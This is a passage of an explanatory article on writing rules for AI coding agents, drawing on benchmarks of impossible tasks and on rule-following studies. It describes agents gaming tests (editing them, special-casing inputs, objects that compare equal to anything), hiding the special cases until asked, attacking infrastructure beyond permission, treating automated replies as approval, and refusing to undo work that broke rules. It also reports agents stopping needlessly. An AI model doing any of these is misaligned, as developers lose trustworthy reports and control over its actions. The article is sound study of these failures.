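GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, although the prompt told it not to modify the tests and to stop if it found a flawed one. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Agents cheated in four ways:

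- They edited the test.
- They wrote special code for the test's exact inputs.
- They counted how often the test had called a function, so that the function could return a different result the second time.
- They returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

Only the first of these breaks a rule against editing tests. Test editing made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 made substantial use of all four methods.

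### A stricter ban or a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four prohibited modifying the tests. The loosest also told the model to pass every test, and the next loosest omitted that instruction. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the tasks with either of these prompts. The strictest prompt told the model to evaluate the tests critically, to stop and explain if it found a flawed one, and not to "carve out" code to pass it. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of tasks and o3 on 33%.

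The strictest prompt combined the instruction to stop with a broader ban, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each. The models had no editing tools, so they could leave the tests alone, as the looser prompts asked, and still cheat by writing code that satisfied both contradictory tests. The strictest prompt prohibited that too.

Another experiment, on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, separates the two better. In the main runs, the prompt told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but they couldn't, because the harness made them complete a fixed number of turns and kept sending them the failures. The researchers then told agents to submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention` if they found an error in the task, and the harness ended the run as soon as an agent submitted it.

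| Prompt and harness | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on editing tests | 66% | Not reported | 55% |
| The same ban, a ban on carving out code, and an instruction to stop | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| All of that, plus a message that ends the run | 9% | 12% | A much smaller reduction |

For GPT-5, the stricter wording lowered the cheating rate by 12 percentage points, and the working exit lowered it by another 45. Ending the run also removes later chances to cheat, but that probably explains little of the drop, because allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all the models only from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues also report that the exit reduced performance relatively little on the original, solvable tasks.

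It isn't clear why Opus 4.1 benefited so little. Perhaps a model that usually edits tests treats a faulty test as something to repair, so it never asks for help. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been told to leave the test alone, but it reversed a faulty assertion and added a comment explaining why the original couldn't be right.

Restricting access to the tests reduces this kind of cheating without relying on the agent to stop. When the researchers made the tests read-only, agents kept their performance on solvable tasks, and the restriction was particularly effective with Opus 4.1. It couldn't prevent agents from writing special cases for the tests or creating objects that compare equal to anything. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only tests are therefore the obvious choice for an agent that tends to edit tests,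 and the escape hatch remains useful against the other methods.

### Newer models

All the models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reran the benchmark's LiveCodeBench half on three newer Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of the one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 on 6% and Haiku 5.5 on 3%. None of the three passed a conflicting task. Every cheat was a special case, such as an early return for the one input with a wrong expected result.

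Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's prompt telling it not to special-case tests. On the same 60 one-off tasks, cheats fell from 22 to 1, and the model did just as well on the solvable originals. Telling it that someone would review its work, or that the session was being recorded, reduced cheats to between 6 and 8. The ban didn't include an escape hatch, so a ban can evidently be enough when it names the cheat the model uses. Sonnet 5.5 cheated only by special-casing tests, but the same ban would have left o3 with several other methods.

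A smaller experiment in *Truthgate* comes close to testing a ban and an escape hatch separately. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, worked on small repositories with contradictory tests and could submit each task as done or not done. Without a ban on editing tests, it correctly submitted "not done" in 3 of 12 runs. With a ban, it did so in 8 of 12. When the prompt included both the ban and the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", it did so in all 12. Half of the ban-only prompts also warned that "not done" would block a release, but two of the four failures came without that warning. The difference between 8 and 12 favors the escape hatch, but it could be chance with so few runs.

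A developer who wants to hear about a faulty test should explicitly ask for a report. Ghosh found that in all 52 of their cheats, Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special case until asked for a final report, and then always disclosed it.

Anthropic's own tests of impossible tasks compare results with and without a prompt that discourages hacking, which here means passing by illegitimate means. *Reward Hacking* gives the rates for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and the earlier Opus 4.6:

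| Impossible tasks | Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The prompt helped Mythos Preview on both kinds of task. Opus 4.6 improved less on coding, and its rate went up on computer use, though this may be noise. These figures can't separate the effect of a ban from that of an escape hatch either, since they show only the effect of the whole prompt. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) list no impossible coding test in their contents, so they offer no direct comparison.

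OpenAI has reported a much larger improvement from one model to the next. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from security challenges that are extremely difficult or impossible. In each challenge, an agent has to break into a target and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI put a second copy of the flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 48% for Sol and the same zero for Astra.

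OpenAI compared models here, not instructions, so the result isn't evidence for or against escape hatches. It does suggest that the choice of model can matter more than a sentence in the prompt. The result may not hold in real work, because Astra's written reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that these challenges were impossible on purpose, and a model may behave differently when it treats a task as a test.

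An explicit ban still reduced Astra's malicious actions in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation, which OpenAI includes in the same system card. The institute gave the model simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules put it off limits.

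### Agents keep working unless stopping counts as success

An impossible test gives an agent a visible reason to stop. In many other situations, the agent could easily finish the task but shouldn't, because of a rule or the facts. Agents are worse at holding back in these cases.

Yang and colleagues found that their agents almost never declined to contribute to projects that ban AI-written code. They also tested rules that reserve a step for a person. Such a rule might say that a human must open the pull request. This is close to an escape hatch because it names somebody who can take over. None of the four agents handed over the step in any of its 9 or 10 runs. With so few runs, the true rate at which an agent hands over the step could be as high as about a third.

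The researchers then followed up on each run that broke a ban on AI contributions by sending the agent one message that named the rule and asked it to withdraw its work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 of 30 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none of 30. When the message instead pointed out that an agent had skipped a required check, overall compliance rose to at least 90% for every agent.

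Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist instructions that undo it. That fits the responses to the message, but it can't be the whole explanation, because three of the agents also never declined when the ban was in their context file from the beginning, before there was any work to undo. The ban also conflicted with the user's request, and in the text they added, the researchers never told an agent at the start that declining with a reason would count as completing the task.

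In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, tested whether agents leave a program alone when its bug has already been fixed. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each, and then gave the agent the original bug report. The agent should have left the program unchanged, although it could add tests or documentation. Across five models, agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

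For two of the models, the researchers varied the instructions that came with the bug report. The table shows how often the agent correctly left the program unchanged.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug. If it is gone, report that and change nothing. Otherwise fix it. | 80.5% | 88.5% |

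The last two rows differ mainly in the escape hatch, which raised correct abstention by 15 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 41 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Telling the agent to check for the bug did not help Sonnet 4.6 on its own and made GPT-5.4 mini worse, probably because the prompt still ended with an order to fix something.

The transcripts of Sonnet 4.6 help explain this. A language model classified Sonnet as having recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs with the plain instruction to reproduce it, and in 81.0% of runs with the escape hatch. These rates are similar, but without the escape hatch Sonnet was more likely to change the program anyway. More reasoning didn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 mini was given only the bug report, raising its reasoning effort from low to extra high increased correct abstention from 61.5% to 65.8%, which could be chance.

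Even this comparison doesn't isolate permission to stop, since "change nothing" is also a ban, though a complete escape hatch should include one.

Outside coding, OpenAI tested a confirmation policy that told models when to pause for the user's approval, for example before certain purchases or messages. The models worked in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project software, and every task had a safe way to finish. With the policy, harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra started with a lower overall rate, which went from 3.4% to 3.0%. These figures don't measure how often models asked for approval they didn't need.

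### The agent has to notice the problem

An agent can use an escape hatch only if it recognises that the hatch applies. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a Django database setting use a new option name instead of an outdated one. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when both were present. The agent wrote code to match the test and described this as maintaining backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or was making an excuse. If it had misunderstood, an instruction to report flawed tests would not have helped, because the agent would not have recognised the test as flawed.

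Ghosh looked at when cheating happened in 55 runs and found that an escape hatch tied to repeated failure, such as "after three failed attempts, stop and ask", would often come too late. In 16 of the runs, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the program, before running any tests. Runs with cheating didn't have longer streaks of failed tests than runs without it. These agents seem to have read the tests, seen the contradiction and written code to fit it, all within a few turns. An instruction to compare the tests with the specification before writing any code would come early enough. Ghosh did this analysis after the experiment and only on short tasks, so agents on longer tasks may cheat at other points.

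Agents notice the problem more easily when they have good evidence. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's history and a working test environment, Sonnet 4.6 with only the bug report correctly left the program unchanged in 50.0% of runs, down from 65.0%. With the escape hatch, it still did so in 72.9% of runs because the instructions prompted it to check for itself. Developers can help by giving the agent the specification, the project's history and a way to run the tests.

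### An agent may stop too soon

The escape hatch that kept agents from changing repaired code also made them more likely to leave broken code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the bug, so the agent should have changed the program every time.

| | Sonnet 4.6, bug report alone | Sonnet 4.6, with escape hatch | GPT-5.4 mini, bug report alone | GPT-5.4 mini, with escape hatch |
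|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Fixed the bug | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

Agents already did badly without an escape hatch on bugs that an earlier fix had failed to resolve, and adding one made the results somewhat worse. They fixed slightly fewer bugs, which could be chance, but the rise in runs where they changed nothing is harder to attribute to chance. A likely reason is that a failed fix can make the example in the bug report work while leaving related cases broken, so an agent that tries only that example will conclude that the bug is gone. The escape hatch did no measurable harm on ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix.

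AgentGuard's rules also led agents to abandon some feasible work. An instruction to resist mistaken complaints can also cause agents to leave work unfinished. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that standard agents edited their code after more than half of mistaken complaints. But with a blunt rule to stand firm, one model left its unfinished code unchanged after 54% to 70% of correct complaints.

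In the paper's alternative, the agent records which requirements it has tested before it replies. If a complaint concerns something that has passed its tests, the agent can ask the user for a concrete failing case. If it concerns something unfinished, the agent goes back to work. This cut unnecessary edits by 38% to 60%, and in the test with correct complaints, the agent attempted a fix for all 11. Eleven complaints is a small sample, but the results suggest that agents decide better when to stop if they rely on a record of what they have checked.

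Whether the trade is worth making depends largely on how often the agent meets a task it can't finish within the rules. Call that share of tasks q. Let r be the amount by which the escape hatch lowers the cheating rate on those tasks, and s the share of all other tasks on which the agent now stops needlessly. Then, for every 100 tasks:

cheats prevented = 100 × q × r

needless stops = 100 × (1 − q) × s

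Suppose 5% of tasks are impossible, the escape hatch lowers cheating on them by 45 percentage points, as it did for GPT-5, and the agent stops needlessly on 3% of the rest. For every 100 tasks, the escape hatch then prevents about 2.3 cheats and causes about 2.9 needless stops. Many developers would accept that, because a needless stop appears in the agent's report and requires another run, while a cheat looks like a success until somebody finds it.

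With q at 1%, the same escape hatch would prevent about one cheat for every seven needless stops, a worse tradeoff for a low-stakes project. q would be much higher for an agent that works through a bug tracker. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an older study in which up to 49% of bug reports were duplicates, and many of those bugs may already be fixed.

### Nobody may be there to answer

In *ImpossibleBench*, the run ended as soon as the agent asked for human help. Stopping there would waste the rest of an overnight run, but an agent that keeps going has to decide what it may do without an answer.

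OpenAI describes a compromise in Codex, where Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions on minor matters but waits for the user on consequential ones. This suits an unattended run better than stopping altogether, though it relies on the model to tell the two apart.

Asking for permission also doesn't help if the agent doesn't wait for a real answer. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated security challenges, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after getting only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. Similarly, the agent that Cuadros and Maiga studied mistook a person's ambiguous reply for approval.

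A harness that automatically replies "continue" whenever an agent pauses can defeat the escape hatch. If the harness must send something, a safer message would state that no person has read the request or approved the action. A loop that automatically returns test failures until every test passes also fits poorly with an instruction to stop at a faulty test. The developer should give the agent a way to leave the loop, as Zhong and colleagues did.

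### An escape hatch depends on an "if"

Conditional wording lowered compliance in the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues, but the results for repaired bugs show that a conditional escape hatch can still work well. The phrase "if the issue is not present" changed what both models did in a large share of runs, though Sonnet 4.6 still made unnecessary changes in about a fifth of its runs.

The prompt that Gloaguen and colleagues used may have worked partly because it began with a command to reproduce the bug, rather than with the condition. The command applied to every task, and the agent needed the result to decide what to do next. Sonnet 4.6 tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of runs with the bug report alone, and in 81.5% with the escape hatch.

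A developer can give a rule about faulty tests the same structure. It starts with a command that the agent can follow on every task: "Before editing anything, compare each failing test with the specification and write down whether they agree." The condition comes next: "If they disagree, leave the test unchanged, report it and finish the rest." This particular rule hasn't been tested, but it makes the agent look for the problem before it starts on a solution, and it leaves a written answer that the developer can check.

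## Why listing every unwanted action does not scale

An escape hatch helps when an agent can't finish a task within the rules. But even when an agent could easily finish a task properly, it can do harm in a way nobody thought to forbid. Developers often respond by adding another ban. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% of developers said they had changed rules to correct an agent's errors, most often by appending prohibitions.

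A list that grows this way still leaves out some harmful actions. When a ban works, the agent may take the nearest equivalent that isn't on the list. Developers have to keep the rules consistent with each other and with a changing project. They also worry that a long list is too much for a model to follow, but the evidence for that is more mixed than for the other problems.

### Coverage: the ways to lose data during a cleanup

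Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up disk space on a machine that holds a research project's code, its results and a test database. The agent has to delete something, but the developer doesn't want it to delete anything the user needs. Each ban in this table is broader than the one before.

| Ban | How the agent could still lose the user's data |
|---|---|
| Never run `rm -rf`. | Run `find` with its `-delete` option, or write a Python script that removes the folder. |
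| Never delete the user's files, with any command. | Move one file onto another with the same name, or send a command's output to an existing file. Either replaces what was there. |
| Never delete or overwrite the user's files. | Drop a table from the test database. |
| Never delete or overwrite the user's files or database records. | Move results to a temporary folder that the system empties at restart, or shorten the time a server keeps its backups. |

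A ban on any action that could lose data would cover the harmful actions that narrower bans miss. But read strictly, it would also forbid the cleanup, because the agent can't be certain that nobody needs an old log file.

A capable model may well recognise that a ban on `rm -rf` is meant to protect files and avoid deleting them with `find` too, even if the prompt doesn't mention `find`. But how far a model extends a rule varies. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that this model reads prompts literally, especially at lower effort, and doesn't silently extend an instruction from one item to another.

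A program that checks commands against a list can't catch anything the list leaves out. Aliabadi recorded agent failures in a personal repository of notes and scripts. One script there blocked `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, but it looked for "reset" directly after "git" and so missed the same command with a folder option in between. In another incident, an agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then included it in the change log entry about the removal. The secret scanner didn't check that log.

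Researchers ran into similar problems long before language models. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, described actions in formal logic so that a program could work out their results. If the description of painting a block mentions only its colour, the program can't deduce that the block is still in the same place. The programmer has to add a statement for each property that each action doesn't change. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that could mean close to 100,000 statements. The need for all these statements is known as the frame problem. The related qualification problem concerns the conditions an action needs to work. McCarthy's example in *Circumscription* (1980) is crossing a river by rowing boat, which requires oars, a hull that doesn't leak and any number of other things.

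Logicians have mostly dealt with both problems by using defaults, such as assuming that a property stays the same unless something is known to change it. A default can also help a developer, who is setting rules for what an agent may do rather than predicting what will happen, because it covers cases that nobody listed. One such default is "Leave everything outside the task as you found it."

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought this problem into AI safety under the name "negative side effects". Its example is a robot that has to carry a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but couldn't do so for everything else a robot might disturb. One of the paper's proposals is to penalise the robot for any change to its environment. If the penalty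 is based on how the environment was at the start, the robot might try to prevent changes that would have happened without it. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but the robot would still be penalised for moving the box.

The same difficulty arises when a developer asks an agent to free up disk space. "Change nothing outside the task" works well for a bug fix, where the developer can say which files the fix should involve, but it does little here because the agent has to decide what to remove as part of the task.

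### Substitution: the agent takes the next-best option

Yudkowsky describes a related problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If a system picks whichever option best serves its goal, and a designer blocks that option, the system will pick the next best, which is often very similar. A system that pursues human happiness by giving people heroin might switch to cocaine if its designer bans heroin. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with very capable systems that search hard for the best option, and it isn't clear how well that describes today's coding agents. A milder version of the problem appears in their choice of fonts.

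In a sample prompt for developers who want less generic web pages, Anthropic tells the model to avoid overused fonts, including Inter, Roboto and Arial. A few lines later, Anthropic adds that the model still tends to converge on common choices, such as Space Grotesk, which wasn't on the first list. Anthropic doesn't publish counts from before and after the ban, so the ban may not have caused the convergence. But banning only the first three fonts evidently wouldn't have given a developer the variety they wanted.

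Claude Opus 4.8 designs pages with cream backgrounds, serif type and terracotta accents by default. Anthropic says in its guide to the model that an instruction such as "don't use cream" tends to move the model to a different fixed palette instead of producing variety.

Banning one font can make an agent's pages look more alike. Suppose that without a ban an agent uses Inter on 60% of pages, Space Grotesk on 30% and other fonts on 10%. If a ban on Inter works perfectly and the other fonts keep their relative proportions, Space Grotesk's share rises to 75% (30/40), which is higher than Inter's share was before the ban.

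The same calculation shows when a ban on a harmful action is worthwhile. Let b be the probability of the banned action, and u the total probability of equivalents that are just as harmful but not on the list. Then:

harmful share before the ban = b + u

harmful share after the ban = u ÷ (1 − b)

If an agent would delete files with `rm` in 30% of runs, delete them another way in 3% and archive them in 67%, banning `rm` cuts deletions from 33% of runs to about 4%, assuming the other actions keep their relative frequencies. If it would delete them another way in 30% of runs and archive them in 40%, the ban cuts deletions only from 60% to 43%. These figures are invented, and a real ban may also make the agent less likely to delete files in other ways. But they fit the results on impossible coding tasks, where one ban was nearly enough to stop Claude Sonnet 5.5 from cheating because it had only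 one way to cheat.

Anthropic recommends that developers either specify a concrete alternative to the palettes, down to the colour codes, or have the model propose four different visual directions and let the user pick one. The first is a positive directive, and it works because a page has only one palette, so specifying it rules out the rest. The second doesn't require the developer to know the default.

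Even so, prompts for web design tend to contain lists of bans. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* reproduces one from Anthropic's design tool, which bans Inter, Roboto and Arial, and also Fraunces, one of the typefaces in Opus 4.8's default style. OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions* limits purple gradients, beige and cream, dark blue and slate, and brown and orange, and tells the model to scan the page's colours before it finishes. These lists don't show the order in which entries were added, but they include both purple gradients, an older cliché, and cream, which became a later model's default.

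*Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* describes an attempt to stop agents from presenting unfinished work as a sensible choice, with phrases such as "for now" and "minimal diff". When the prompt banned "for now", agents wrote "in the interim" instead, and the list of phrases kept growing. This is one developer's account, and it gives no counts. Banning a phrase invites substitutes because an agent can leave work unfinished whatever words it uses to describe it. A better rule would require the agent to list every deliverable and state whether it exists.

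### Is a long list too much for the model?

The usual argument against long lists is that small failure rates compound. In *Harness-IF*, the most compliant model followed about 86% of the rules that applied. If an agent follows each of ten rules 86% of the time, and each result is independent of the others, it follows all ten in

0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

or about 22% of runs. With 30 rules, the figure is about 1%. To follow all ten rules in 80% of runs, the agent would need to follow each one about 97.8% of the time.

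Independence is a strong assumption. If an agent follows either every rule or none in a given run, it follows all ten in 86% of runs. If its failures are spread out, so that each bad run breaks only one or two rules, it might never follow all ten. An average of 86% per rule is therefore compatible with following all ten rules in anywhere from 0% to 86% of runs.

An average also hides differences between rules. Suppose the agent always follows eight of the ten rules and follows each of the other two 30% of the time. The average is still 86%, but if compliance with those two rules is independent, the agent follows all ten in only 9% of runs (0.3²). This is closer to what Voria and colleagues found in real projects, where agents followed most instructions either always or never. If an agent never follows one of the rules, it never follows the whole list, however short the list is.

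*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, followed each of six coding style rules when given one at a time. It always included the licence notice, indented correctly and documented its functions. It followed the rule on comparisons 99.2% of the time, the limit on line length 86.8% and the rule on the length of variable names 79.4%. If those rates held with all six rules together, and failures were independent, it would follow all of them about 68% of the time. Deleting the three rules it always followed would not change that figure. To raise it, the developer would have to remove or fix the rules that the model sometimes broke.

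#### What happens as rules accumulate

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the independence assumption directly. She gave 15 models short writing tasks with between 1 and 12 requirements, drawn from 36 types such as an exact number of sentences or a ban on a certain letter. Programs checked every answer. The average share of requirements that models met followed this curve, where k is the number of requirements:

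share met = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

With eight requirements (k = 8), this gives about 41%, but models met all eight in 5.7% of answers. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement less than half the time when there were seven or more.

Within each model, failures on different requirements were nearly independent. On a scale where 0 means two failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together, pairs of requirements averaged 0.067. The main exceptions were requirements that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail every requirement that involves counting sentences.

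Even so, multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer. If every model met each requirement independently 40.7% of the time, less than 0.1% of answers would meet all eight, far below the 5.7% that Vasileva observed. The average combines strong models, which often meet all eight, with weak ones that almost never do. The compounding formula therefore needs rates from the model and rules the developer uses.

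Besides compounding, each rule becomes less reliable as more are added. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules concerned things like the number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table compares Claude Sonnet 5's results with those expected if each rule stayed as reliable as it was in the ten-rule prompts.

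| Number of rules | Answers that followed every rule | Expected if reliability per rule stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

All five models scored at or very near zero by 80 rules, whether Eliav wrote the rules as a list, a table or prose. But a short essay is also harder to write when it has to include dozens of specific words. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, criticizes such studies in general because adding instructions usually also changes the task's difficulty.

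Kutomanov's own test avoids most of that problem by using meaningless text and rules that each replace one word with another. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word needed replacing, it could follow only about half as many. The number of rules the model can follow therefore depends on how often it has to apply them.

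#### Tests with hundreds of instructions

Other tests suggest that long lists are much less of a problem. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test with newer models, which did so well on 500 words that Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000, although it sometimes declined to finish the report. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half at 5,000.

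These results are compatible with Eliav's because the two tests count success differently. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words still omits 50, so it would fail by Eliav's measure. Requiring a word is also an especially easy rule to follow, because the model only has to satisfy it once, whereas it has to obey a ban on editing tests throughout the session. Arize describes the test as a proxy, not proof that models follow every kind of instruction in a long file.

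Results for coding agents differed again, with no steady decline in compliance as the context file grew. When McMillan tested files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, Claude Code added the required comment to 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% of functions, respectively. The task mattered more, since compliance was 45.1% when the agent refactored a sidebar and 71.3% when it built a new analytics page. Zhang and colleagues also found fairly stable pass rates from 0 to 50 rules.

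Extra rules seem to hurt performance mainly when they apply to the same piece of work, though these figures are not conclusive because only one rule was scored. *LIFT* (2026) also supports this. When the number of constraints on each section of a document stayed the same, constraints elsewhere in the document affected frontier models only mildly, though smaller models got worse.

This somewhat favors lists of bans, because few of them are relevant at any given step. An agent renaming a function doesn't have to do anything about a ban on force-pushing. Simple bans also held up well in Vasileva's tests. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only requirement, and kept about 89% of that performance with eight or more requirements. Compliance with requirements about structure, such as the number of paragraphs, fell about twice as fast as compliance with those about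 words. Kutomanov also cites an experiment in which adding a demanding second task hardly affected compliance with prohibitions, but greatly reduced compliance with requirements about the end of an answer.

Avoiding a word is much simpler than protecting a production database, so the exact figures won't carry over. But the main weakness of a long list of bans is probably what it leaves out, since a model that followed every line could still lose data in a way nobody had listed.

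### Upkeep: rules that conflict or go out of date

Each new rule also has to remain true and compatible with the others. When Anthropic read transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The instructions came from different places, including the system prompt and the user's request. Claude could usually infer what the user wanted, but Anthropic says this took more reasoning.

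When a model can't follow two rules at once, it may not choose the one the developer would prefer. Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts with contradictory requirements. In one kind of conflict, models obeyed a ban on digits 91% of the time and never met the requirement that called for digits. In another, they included a required word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban on one of its letters. Developers therefore can't assume that models will generally favor a ban over a conflicting requirement, or the reverse.

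#### The stale-file experiment

A rule can go out of date without anyone editing it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* tested this with 40 small Python projects whose context file specified one convention, such as `print` for progress messages, while the existing code consistently used another. For each of the 16 kinds of convention, some projects reversed which option was in the file and which was in the code, so an agent's general preference for one option couldn't explain the results. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project, twice with a corrective sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without.

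Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned it in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

The corrective sentence says that when documentation and code disagree, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each inconsistency. It raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. In runs with the sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, and the tests always passed.

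This is a very large effect for one line, and nobody has to find the outdated rule first. But in all 40 projects the file was wrong and the code was right. A team that is moving to a new library often writes the new rule before it has converted the old code. The line would then be an instruction to keep using the old library, and could cancel a ban on it. Such a team should state which rules describe the current code and which describe the planned code, and give the code precedence only over rules of the first kind.

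#### A ledger of 118 failures

Aliabadi's record shows upkeep over a longer period, covering 118 agent failures, nearly all from six weeks in autumn 2026, in a repository that three agent tools edited every day. Outdated documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures, although 35 of those came from audits on a single day. Without those 35, it accounts for 13 of the remaining 83. Only four of the 118 failures broke a rule.

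Each new automatic check stopped one kind of outdated statement, but another kind appeared within nine days. The first check covered files that have to change together, and then incorrect counts of skills and scripts appeared. Once a check covered those counts, the documentation used script names that no longer existed. This resembles the coverage problem, except that changes to the project itself produced the new cases.

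The rules also grew quickly, and the main context file went from 916 words to 3,543 in the first two weeks. Aliabadi then limited its size, and the rules moved into other files. Total rule text more than tripled to 17,366 words, fell by about a third after a manual cleanup and then started growing again. This pattern seems common, since Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 repositories in which context files grew by an average of 226% over their lifetimes and older instructions were less likely to be deleted.

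Some of these rules had probably stopped being useful. Aliabadi recreated five past failures and ran each with and without the fix, three times per version, on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent finished four of the tasks. In three of them, the failure never happened, even without the fix. In the fourth, outdated counts appeared in all three runs without the automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

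Three runs can't show that a failure is permanently gone, and only one of the three tests that never failed had removed a written rule. In another, the agent was still told not to use em dashes, so the test couldn't show whether that instruction was necessary. But the exercise took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a developer could afford to repeat it whenever they change models.

A model reviewing the documentation can miss many outdated statements. Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known ones in a single audit, and three audits together found 64%. It rarely raised false alarms, so the audits are worth running, but a clean result doesn't mean the file is up to date.

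### Positive directives need a list too

Replacing every ban with a positive directive doesn't remove these problems. For the cleanup, "move old files to the archive folder" gives the agent a good alternative to deleting them. But it doesn't cover old database records, unused branches or a container's storage, so each needs its own directive. A developer who writes only positive directives has to list situations instead of unwanted actions.

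Positive instructions also go out of date. They made up most of the conventions in the stale-file experiment, such as which function to use for messages, and agents followed them even where they conflicted with the code. An outdated ban often does little harm, since an agent loses nothing by avoiding a deleted script, but an outdated positive instruction can lead the agent to try to run it.

Positive directives are better at preventing substitution, where the model replaces a banned choice with another unwanted one. Specifying a palette limits the model to those colors, while banning a color leaves it free to choose any other. This advantage holds only if the directive excludes the alternatives, as a palette does.

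A developer can limit the agent to a list of permitted actions. If the list omits a useful action, the agent can't do it and the developer finds out, whereas an omission from a list of bans leaves the agent free to do something harmful. This is why permission systems often use lists of permitted actions. For an open-ended task, though, listing every legitimate step is as hopeless as listing every harmful one.

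### A general principle with a reason and a few examples

The alternative is to state the principle that the bans have in common. Anthropic's sample prompt about asking before destructive or irreversible actions states the principle first and then gives examples. An agent that understands the principle can apply it to a command that isn't among the examples.

For the disk cleanup, a rule of this type might be:

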